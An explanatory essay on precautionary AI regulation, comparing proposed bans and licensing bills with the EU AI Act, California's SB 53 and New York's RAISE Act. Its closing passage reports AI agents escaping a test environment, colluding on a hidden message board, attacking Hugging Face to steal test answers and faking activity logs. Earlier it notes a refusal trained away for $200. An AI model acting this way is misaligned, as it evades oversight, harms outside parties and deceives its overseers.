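# Whether Precautionary AI Regulation Can Work, and How It Might Affect Bad Actors

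## What is precautionary AI regulation, and what would count as working?

Precautionary AI regulation is the use of law to restrict advanced artificial intelligence before it has caused serious harm, or before anyone has proved that it will. A legislature might require companies to test a model before selling it or to obtain a licence, or it might pause or ban some kinds of development. Supporters think some harms from AI could be too large or too permanent to learn from afterwards. Critics answer that such laws mostly bind companies that are already careful, and that people who intend harm, or care little about causing it, will carry on as before or behave worse. The strength of that criticism depends on what it means for a law to work and on which law is meant, because the label covers everything from reporting requirements to prison sentences.

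### Weak and strong precaution

The underlying idea comes from environmental law. In the 1970s, German lawmakers banned substances they suspected of damaging the environment, although the evidence was inconclusive. Their term, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, became "precautionary principle" in English. The principle is that lack of proof of harm is not a sufficient reason to put off preventing it.

Governments adopted the best-known weak version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This removes one reason for delay, but a measure still has to be cost-effective, and whoever wants the restriction generally still has to argue for it.

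Six years later, 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went further. They declared that precautionary measures "should be taken" when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the science of cause and effect is unsettled, and that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Their statement also left out Rio's condition about cost. The Rio wording allows a regulator to restrict a product when it is unclear whether the product is dangerous, whereas the Wingspread wording, read strictly, bars a company from selling a product unless it can show that the product is safe. The difference is large for AI because there is no agreed method of proving a general-purpose model safe.

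### Kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

A precautionary rule is a legal restriction or duty that applies before anyone has shown serious harm. Its drafter first has to decide which models to cover. Many drafters base this on compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Drafters use compute because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but nobody knows quite what the model can do until afterwards. Some drafters set the threshold in money instead. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill with a threshold of $100 million of computing power, plus one for revenue.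 The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against models that could cause catastrophic harm.

Training thresholds do little about open-weight models that have already been released. Anyone can download these models' trained parameters, and no company or court can recall the copies.

The mildest kind of rule requires a developer to disclose information about its systems to the government or the public, but lets it decide which systems to release. California's SB 53 is one such law. Another is the Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), which Governor Josh Green signed on 14 July 2026. A duty to disclose is precautionary in a limited sense, because it applies before any harm occurs, though some supporters of disclosure see it as the alternative to precaution. Ball's (2025) draft statute, the *Artificial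 Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, combined transparency duties with a three-year national "learning period" to avoid "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations".

The next approach is testing before release. The US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a programme at the Department of Energy, within 90 days of becoming law, to run standardised and classified tests on advanced systems. Testers would attack the models with techniques that sophisticated outsiders use to get round safeguards. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on 29 September 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, falls between disclosure and testing because it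 combines transparency and reporting with independent evaluation.

Licensing lets the state decide whether a company may sell a model. The company has to wait for an official's approval, whereas under a testing requirement alone it can sell the model unless something stops it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has asked Congress to require licenses for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Its *Vision into Action* applies the Wingspread burden of proof to software by requiring the developer to prove that a system is fit for release, and it lets auditors prohibit the release if they find otherwise.

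A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to some kind of AI development. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, is an indirect example because it targets data centers rather than AI models. A ban has no end date. The bans now being discussed mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though the definitions in the bills differ from this one and from each other.

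### The strongest proposals of 2026

None of them is law. The Hawaii Legislature's *Hawaii Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation Act* (2026), a state bill numbered SB 2923, follows the precautionary principle most literally. Its definition of the principle is at least as strong as Wingspread's: government must act despite uncertainty, the innovator must show that the innovation does no harm, and a substantial possible risk requires regulation "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". Anyone who wanted to deploy an AI product in Hawaii would first have to submit "affirmative proof" of its safety to a new state office.

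The heading of the bill's key clause refers to "prior written approval", but the text requires only that the developer submit the proof, so it is unclear whether the bill creates a licence or a filing duty. (Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Hawaii Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation Act (SB 2572)* (2024) describes an earlier version as requiring approval.) The bill has no compute threshold, and it uses the federal definition of AI, which is broad enough to cover both simple recommendation programs and frontier models. The drafters left the maximum fine blank, although each day of a violation would count as a separate offence.

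*AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an attack on the 2024 version in the libertarian magazine Reason, took the principle to mean that a developer must prove a product "will never ever cause anyone anywhere harm". The 2026 text is milder, since the office would set a higher burden of proof for riskier products and, by implication, a lower one for the rest. But the text does not define safety, and little in its wording would stop the office from adopting Reason's interpretation.

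The bill stalled in committee. State Senator Mike Gabbard sponsored it, and the Senate sent it to committees on 30 January 2026. LegiList's *SB 2923* (2026) shows no action after that, and the session ended on 8 May, according to the Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau (2026). The 2024 attempt also failed. The state's chief information officer opposed it in *Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock* (2024), and LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024) shows that the Senate's consumer protection committee deferred it the same day. House members amended the companion bill so that it created only a working group, according to the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

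The newest proposal is the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that can enable cyberattacks, help build chemical and biological weapons or evade human control, and it would ban the most dangerous of these systems. Including use is important because a company can run a powerful model internally for months without deploying it to customers, and a rule on deployment alone, like Hawaii's, would not cover that. The institute named no sponsor in Congress when it announced the text, so for now this is an advocacy group's proposal.

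Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. The bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced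 dissolution.

Much would depend on how the law defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, sets the threshold at systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models on sale in 2026 are arguably already close to that threshold or over it. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the finished bill as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability, which is a higher threshold, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The same report said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. If it doesn't pass, the bill lapses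 when that Congress's term ends in January 2027.

The British counterpart is more carefully drafted. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the non-profit, which warns of extinction from superintelligence, wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft makes no comparison with human intelligence.

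Most of the draft deals with what comes before such a system, because nobody could safely wait for one to appear. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against improving four skills in AI systems: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. They would first have to lay before Parliament the threats they had in mind and their reasons for thinking the precautions adequate and no wider than necessary, and then review that reasoning at least every six months. Large suppliers of compute (which the draft measures as AI chip capacity, not total operations) would keep a register of who gets how much and for what purpose. Intentionally automating AI research would be a crime in itself. A laboratory that let AI agents choose and run their own experiments on training methods, with no person approving each main stage, could commit the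 offence even if the resulting model were weak. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment, and a company could pay £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The bill is unlikely to pass. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning one without government sponsorship, and such bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (*Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government does not think a ban is the "right approach" (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*), but it is exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

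### Who the rules have to reach

A careful developer spends time or money on safety work, and would do a fair amount of it without any law. A reckless developer does not seek harm but will skip safety work to gain speed or profit. A malicious developer builds or adapts AI to do harm. Reckless and malicious developers, whether they are people, companies or states, are the "bad actors" of the debate, but it is a mistake to treat them alike. A reckless company has offices, investors and customers, and a large enough fine can deter it. A malicious developer may have none of these, and may not need to train a model if it can download and adapt an open-weight one. ControlAI's draft reflects part of this difference, with one offence for intentionally working towards superintelligence, even if the developer means well, and another for "reckless disregard" of the risk.

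The fourth actor is the rival state, a competing government that the rule does not bind, together with the developers under its protection. It need not be reckless or malicious, and could even be more cautious than the country that passed the rule. Unlike with the other actors, only treaties, export controls or other outside pressure can influence it, which is why both the American and the British bills would commit their governments to seeking an international ban. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause in one country without such an agreement. That same week, President Donald Trump expressed the competitive view that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

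Companies can move from one category to another, and a rule can push them in either direction. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models outran their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to honour them. The accusation comes from a political opponent, but it points to the worry that a developer with careful policies can become reckless under pressure from competitors. The same worry applies to the slowdown pledges of September 2026.

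### Three tests of success

The simplest test of a rule is whether the developers it covers behave more safely than they would have without it. Inspectors can look for tests that found problems, releases that were delayed because of those tests, or model thefts that better security prevented. Paperwork is weaker evidence, because a company could send Hawaii's proposed office a thick file of "affirmative proof" without changing its product.

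A rule can pass that test and still leave the world more dangerous, so the second test is whether total risk falls once bad actors have reacted. Critics doubt that it will, for three reasons. The futility objection is that a rule does not change what bad actors do. The displacement objection is that a rule holds back careful developers and less careful ones take their place. The perverse incentive objection is that the rule itself gives people a reason to act more dangerously than they otherwise would, such as by hiding a project or rushing it out before a deadline.

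Some invented numbers help to show how these objections differ in force. Suppose that in a given year careful developers have a 3 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, reckless ones 4 in 1,000 and malicious ones 1 in 1,000, for a total of roughly 8 in 1,000. A rule that halves the first figure and affects nobody else lowers the total to 6.5. The futility objection is right that the rule doesn't affect bad actors, but the rule still reduces the risk. If the rule also drives customers and staff to reckless developers, and their figure rises from 4 to 6, the total becomes 8.5 and the rule has done harm. The break-even point in this example is a rise of 1.5. To defeat a rule on the second test, a critic therefore has to show that it makes bad actors more dangerous, by enough to outweigh the gain among everyone else. Showing that bad actors ignore the rule is not enough, unless careful developers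 posed almost no risk to begin with. The real figures are unknown, and catastrophes are hopefully too rare to count, so any verdict on this test has to rest on models, the behaviour of developers and the history of other technologies.

The third test is whether a rule makes better rules more likely. It matters most for rules that are weak, local or badly drafted, and it can apply to bills that fail. Sobel seems to have had something like this in mind for the British bill, writing that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep" and counting more than 125 parliamentarians behind ControlAI's call for binding regulation. A rule fails this test if its costs or clumsiness turn people against regulation in general. Ball's draft statute, with its learning period, shows that the prospect of many precautionary laws can prompt someone to design a way of avoiding them.

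This is also the easiest test to falsely claim to have met, because the backers of almost any failed bill can say that it moved the debate. Hawaii's legislature, for example, let a strong precautionary bill die in 2024 and another in the spring of 2026, and passed a milder disclosure law in that same 2026 session. The strong bills may have made the disclosure law look reasonable, or legislators might have passed it anyway. The order of events cannot settle which, but evidence that legislators changed their votes or borrowed provisions because of the earlier bills would come closer.

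## Is it reasonable to restrict AI before harm has been shown?

A precautionary rule imposes burdens from the day it takes effect, while the harm it guards against may never come. Supporters accept this because they doubt a government could wait for proof and still act in time. Critics think the burdens of early action are greater than they seem, and that people who fear a disaster tend to overlook them. Whether such a rule is reasonable depends largely on how bad the disaster would be and how much of the risk the rule would remove.

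### Why proof may come too late

Governments usually learn about dangerous products from accidents. That works if the early accidents are small and the product can be taken off the market. Advanced AI may meet neither condition, because the first serious failure could be very large and nobody can recall an open-weight model. A good safety record is only mildly reassuring. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful missions helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the 1986 disaster. A spacecraft with a 1 in 25 chance of destruction on every flight would still complete nine flights about 69% of the time.

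Testing before release helps, but David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* that some dangerous abilities appear only after release, when users give a model new tools or train it further. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes how MIT researchers did this with a Meta model that had cost about $5 million to train and that refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus. After roughly $200 of extra training, it complied. The experiment is good evidence that safeguards on a downloadable model are easy to remove, but weaker evidence that the model made an attack more likely, because, as the professors acknowledge, instructions are not the hardest part of making and using a bioweapon.

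Janků adds that a model too dangerous to release still exists on its developer's computers, where someone could steal it. He therefore wants states to decide which systems are too risky before anyone builds them.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, and AI may be quickly becoming hard to change. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can safeguard it. If a grid operator came to depend on a model, an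 order to withdraw the model could cause blackouts.

Collingridge wanted people to keep uncertain technologies flexible and decisions decentralised, and to move in steps small enough that they could learn from mistakes without much damage. He did not conclude that governments should ban these technologies, and his dilemma is a better argument for releasing AI systems in stages than for banning them permanently.

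### The dispute over evidence

When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a related position that year, writing that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard.

Casper and colleagues reply that companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to produce it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury. A government that demands evidence before it requires disclosure may wait a long time, since much of the evidence would come out through disclosure.

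Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between process and substantive regulation. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems. For food, a nutrition label is a process requirement, while a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules now. They list 15 goals for such rules. In February 2025, they credited the European Union with fully meeting nine, and the United Kingdom and the United States with fully meeting one each, for creating a government AI institute.

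They seem right about disclosure, though they probably understate its burden. They call the downside of registering models above a compute threshold "practically negligible", which is fair if registering only means filing a form, but several of their other goals involve much more than that. In *Rules for Robots* (2023), written for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel notes that disclosure can be burdensome if it brings intrusive audits or exposes company secrets.

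Casper and colleagues' comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is less convincing. Industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation, and a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". But the fact that people misused an argument about cigarettes is poor evidence about the dangers of AI. Casper and colleagues also found that five of Bommasani's co-authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

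This argument does not support the strongest proposals, such as a pause on training or a ban on superintelligence. Those are substantive regulation, and Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a reason against such regulation.

Legislators may be able to get some of the missing evidence without waiting for an accident. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could give legislators a rough estimate of the losses. The probability, which people disagree about more, would be harder to estimate this way.

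### Regulating the technology itself

Arbel and colleagues make a legal case for going further than disclosure. They argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, from design and training to deployment, as well as particular uses such as credit scoring. People can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never intended, so a separate law for each use would leave gaps. Courts act only after harm has occurred, and they may struggle to trace it to anyone. Arbel and colleagues therefore favour requiring companies to get a licence before developing a new system or putting one to a new use.

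One example is a training run at OpenAI in which a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what human raters liked least. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The model produced sexually explicit text but caused no apparent damage. A similar error with a far more capable system might be serious, and a rule that applied only when a system is sold would come too late to prevent it.

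Arbel and colleagues do not think a catastrophe is likely, but they argue that because nobody can predict AI's harms or benefits with confidence, a government may reasonably choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

### What caution costs

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, made the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option. A regulator who must prevent any serious possible harm cannot approve a new medicine, because it might have deadly side effects, and cannot refuse it, because patients might die without it. People who think the principle gives clear advice are noticing some risks and overlooking others. This objection damages strong versions, such as Hawaii's bill, much more than the Rio wording, which calls only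 for cost-effective measures.

In 2018, Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer tried to count the overlooked risks of regulatory delay in Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*. They defend what they call permissionless innovation, in which developers are mostly free to try things and the law deals with harm afterwards. They blame the slow American approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, for up to 15,000 deaths. For driverless cars, they cite a model in which a 5% regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25% delay leads to 112,400.

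Those road figures assumed that self-driving cars would turn out much safer than human drivers, which nobody could be sure of in 2018. The assumption was at least right in direction, since Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe the cars as safer than humans. But O'Sullivan and Thierer apply a double standard by counting benefits that have not happened yet while warning against policy based on "speculative fears". Anyone who accepts forecasts of lives saved should also consider forecasts of lives lost. They do allow an exception for "true and immediate threats", including existential ones, so their dispute with supporters of precaution is partly about how wide that exception should be.

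Broughel worries that people will use such an exception to justify any sacrifice, because even a minute probability of human extinction can seem to warrant it. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward that will almost certainly never arrive. To guard against this, Broughel demands empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that the solution would work. Asking for evidence that a solution would work is reasonable, but direct evidence of extinction would come too late to use. A better test would be evidence for the steps leading to it, such as evidence that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. Broughel comes close to this view, because he accepts strict controls on risks that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software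 that makes pathogens easy to produce.

It is also doubtful that the risk from AI is tiny. Arbel and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them. They may be right, but a lack of data does not show that the risk is small.

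Broughel would make resilience the default instead of prevention. Resilience, for him, mostly means letting markets make society richer and so better able to cope with whatever happens. He lists eight scenarios for human-level AI and finds that resilience is clearly better in four and prevention in none. The count is weak evidence because it gives every scenario equal weight, and because one of the four is that human-level AI is impossible, which was easier to believe in 2023.

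Kapoor and colleagues proposed a different kind of resilience in November 2026. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They favour a broad set of defences, including serious institutional reform, and put resilience at the centre because they consider it the most neglected part. A hospital that can keep treating patients through a cyberattack is resilient in this sense. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to making the status quo a goal in itself. Narayanan and Kapoor were more hostile to strong measures in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They warned that drastic interventions against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

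Resilience has an advantage against bad actors because a hospital's defences work even if the attacker has ignored every AI law. It can also stop a small disaster from growing into a large one. But it cannot help after a loss from which nobody recovers, so it cannot fully replace prevention.

### A delay with a price

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can delay a new class of AI systems by a year. The systems would speed up medical research, so the delay is certain to cause 50,000 deaths. Without the delay, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people, which is an expected loss of 100,000 lives. If engineers can use the year to remove the whole risk, the delay saves an expected 50,000 lives on balance. The delay would break even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 20,000.

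The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is a million lives and the delay is clearly justified. If it is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 1,000 lives and the delay is a serious mistake. Nobody can confidently tell which case applies to advanced AI. The size of the loss matters just as much. Anyone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent will favour delay at almost any probability, which is the step Broughel warns about. The delay also helps only if somebody learns something useful during the year. Otherwise, the government has only moved the same risk to the following year.

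Now suppose that some developers ignore the delay, and that those who obey it account for only 40% of the risk. The delay then prevents 40,000 expected deaths instead of 100,000. It may also hold back fewer medical benefits, because the developers who ignore it will still deliver some.

| Developers who obey the delay | Lives lost to the delay | Expected deaths prevented | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
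| All of them | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Those with 40% of the risk and 90% of the benefits | 45,000 | 40,000 | −5,000 |
| Those with 40% of the risk and 40% of the benefits | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

With these figures, the delay is worthwhile as long as the obedient developers' share of the risk is more than half their share of the benefits, assuming other developers behave exactly as they would have without the rule. The delay is therefore worthwhile if the obedient developers are about as dangerous, relative to the good they do, as everyone else. It may not be if they are careful companies that produce most of the medicine and less than half of the danger.

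### Planning for the worst case

Maximin seems to avoid the problem of unknown probabilities because it compares only the worst outcomes. If everyone obeys and the delay removes the whole risk, the worst outcome is 50,000 deaths with the delay and a billion without it. Maximin therefore favours the delay whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. But applied to everything, the same rule would stop people from crossing the road to see a friend, because they could be killed on the way.

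In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built on conditions from John Rawls to argue that maximin is reasonable when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. He added that the threats must be realistic, which should exclude Pascal's mugger.

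Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and the dispute over surveys suggests that reliable probabilities are lacking. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone with an untreatable cancer may care enormously about what AI could add. Arbel and colleagues reply that human existence is already extremely valuable, that people will keep innovating without super-capable AI, and that later generations can speed up if they want to. This is fairly persuasive where the danger is extinction, but it would not justify holding back a useful medical tool over an ordinary safety risk. They also argue that many of AI's benefits come with built-in harms, as when growth puts people out of work. This argument is less persuasive, because their own list of benefits includes early diagnosis of disease, which has no such harm.

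Sunstein has suggested replacing the precautionary principle with an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. This deals with much of his own objection, because almost every option carries some risk but far fewer threaten a catastrophe. The paralysis returns if restricting AI and not restricting it could both lead to catastrophe. AI might help to stop an exceptionally lethal pandemic, for example, and Broughel notes that the global surveillance some people propose for controlling AI could lead to a worldwide totalitarian state. Arbel and colleagues answer that a government could relax its rules in an emergency. They recognise that critics may think this would leave too little time to develop the AI needed, but they consider that a poor reason to avoid all regulation.

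Taken literally, maximin can recommend against a delay that some developers will ignore. If one of those developers can still cause the catastrophe, the worst outcome with the delay is a billion deaths plus the deaths from the delay itself, which is worse than the worst outcome without it. This holds even if the delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by 90%, because maximin compares only the worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are. So anyone defending a rule that some bad actors will evade cannot rely on maximin alone. They have to argue that the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by enough to justify the harm it causes, which requires at least rough probabilities and some idea of who will obey.

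### Matching the rule to the risk

Proportionality is a more modest standard. A proportionate rule is as strict as the size and likelihood of the harm justify, and no stricter than it needs to be. A government can require incident reports on fairly weak evidence, because reports cost little and the requirement is easy to drop later. A ban backed by prison sentences is justified only if there is a credible way for catastrophe to happen and the ban has a good chance of preventing most of the harm.

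By this standard, Hawaii's bill is too broad because it covers even simple recommendation programs. ControlAI's draft is better because it requires ministers to justify the breadth of their precautions. But its ban on automating AI research is proportionate only if such automation is a step towards losing control of AI.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West observe in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that legislatures and civil society have not agreed on this for AI, and that technologists have set the thresholds instead. In the worked example, an AI company would decide whether getting its own product to market a year earlier justifies a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion deaths.

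## What have precautionary AI laws changed so far?

The laws passed so far mostly let AI companies decide how much risk is tolerable and require them to document their decision. The three that matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. All three are near the mild end of the range from disclosure to bans, and none requires a company to get government approval before releasing a model.

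### The three laws

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider also has to test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

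These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter is precautionary in the full sense, except that each company that signs it chooses the level of risk it will accept. The company must set that level in advance and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it.

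European legislators have since postponed other parts of the Act. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now start in December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products will start in August 2028. The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

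California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to McKay in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, it covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but most of its duties fall on developers that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime by an AI, or loss of control.

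The law also covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where the Governor's Office of Emergency Services collects the reports.

SB 53 only requires developers to describe "whether and how" they manage the risks, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Because the law sets no safety standard, a company could comply with a minimal framework, but it would have to follow it, since breaking its own framework is also a violation.

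New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought most of it into line with SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has a compliance record under it yet.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
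| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for most duties | $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | Depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025 (enforcement from August 2026) | January 2026 | January 2027 |

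A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Such a company takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. If SB 53 changes what it does, publicity or fear of later lawsuits will probably matter more than the fine.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to hire outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contained the same requirement, but legislators removed it.

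### Published frameworks and signatures

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, as SB 53 requires, but they did so before the law existed, so the frameworks are weak evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour. Cal OES acknowledges that publishing them was already an industry practice among the major developers, and CSIS notes that 20 leading companies signed safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS also found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, while the heaviest bills failed.

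SB 53 added a penalty for companies that break their own safety promises. The first public test came within six weeks, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework promised. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in this case, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The dispute was over ambiguous wording that OpenAI had written, a predictable weakness of a law that enforces whatever a company has promised.

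Most large Western developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

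Signing the safety chapter seems to be a poor indicator of how safe a company is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and ranked Mistral last. Two of the three had signed the chapter. The institute campaigns for strict rules and the grades rest on its reviewers' judgement, so they are not a neutral measure. They also date from July 2026, a month before the Commission could punish anyone, and might look different after a few years of enforcement.

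### An attack that nobody had to report in California

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that some of them had set up, and that 700 joined the attack. According to the research group METR, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

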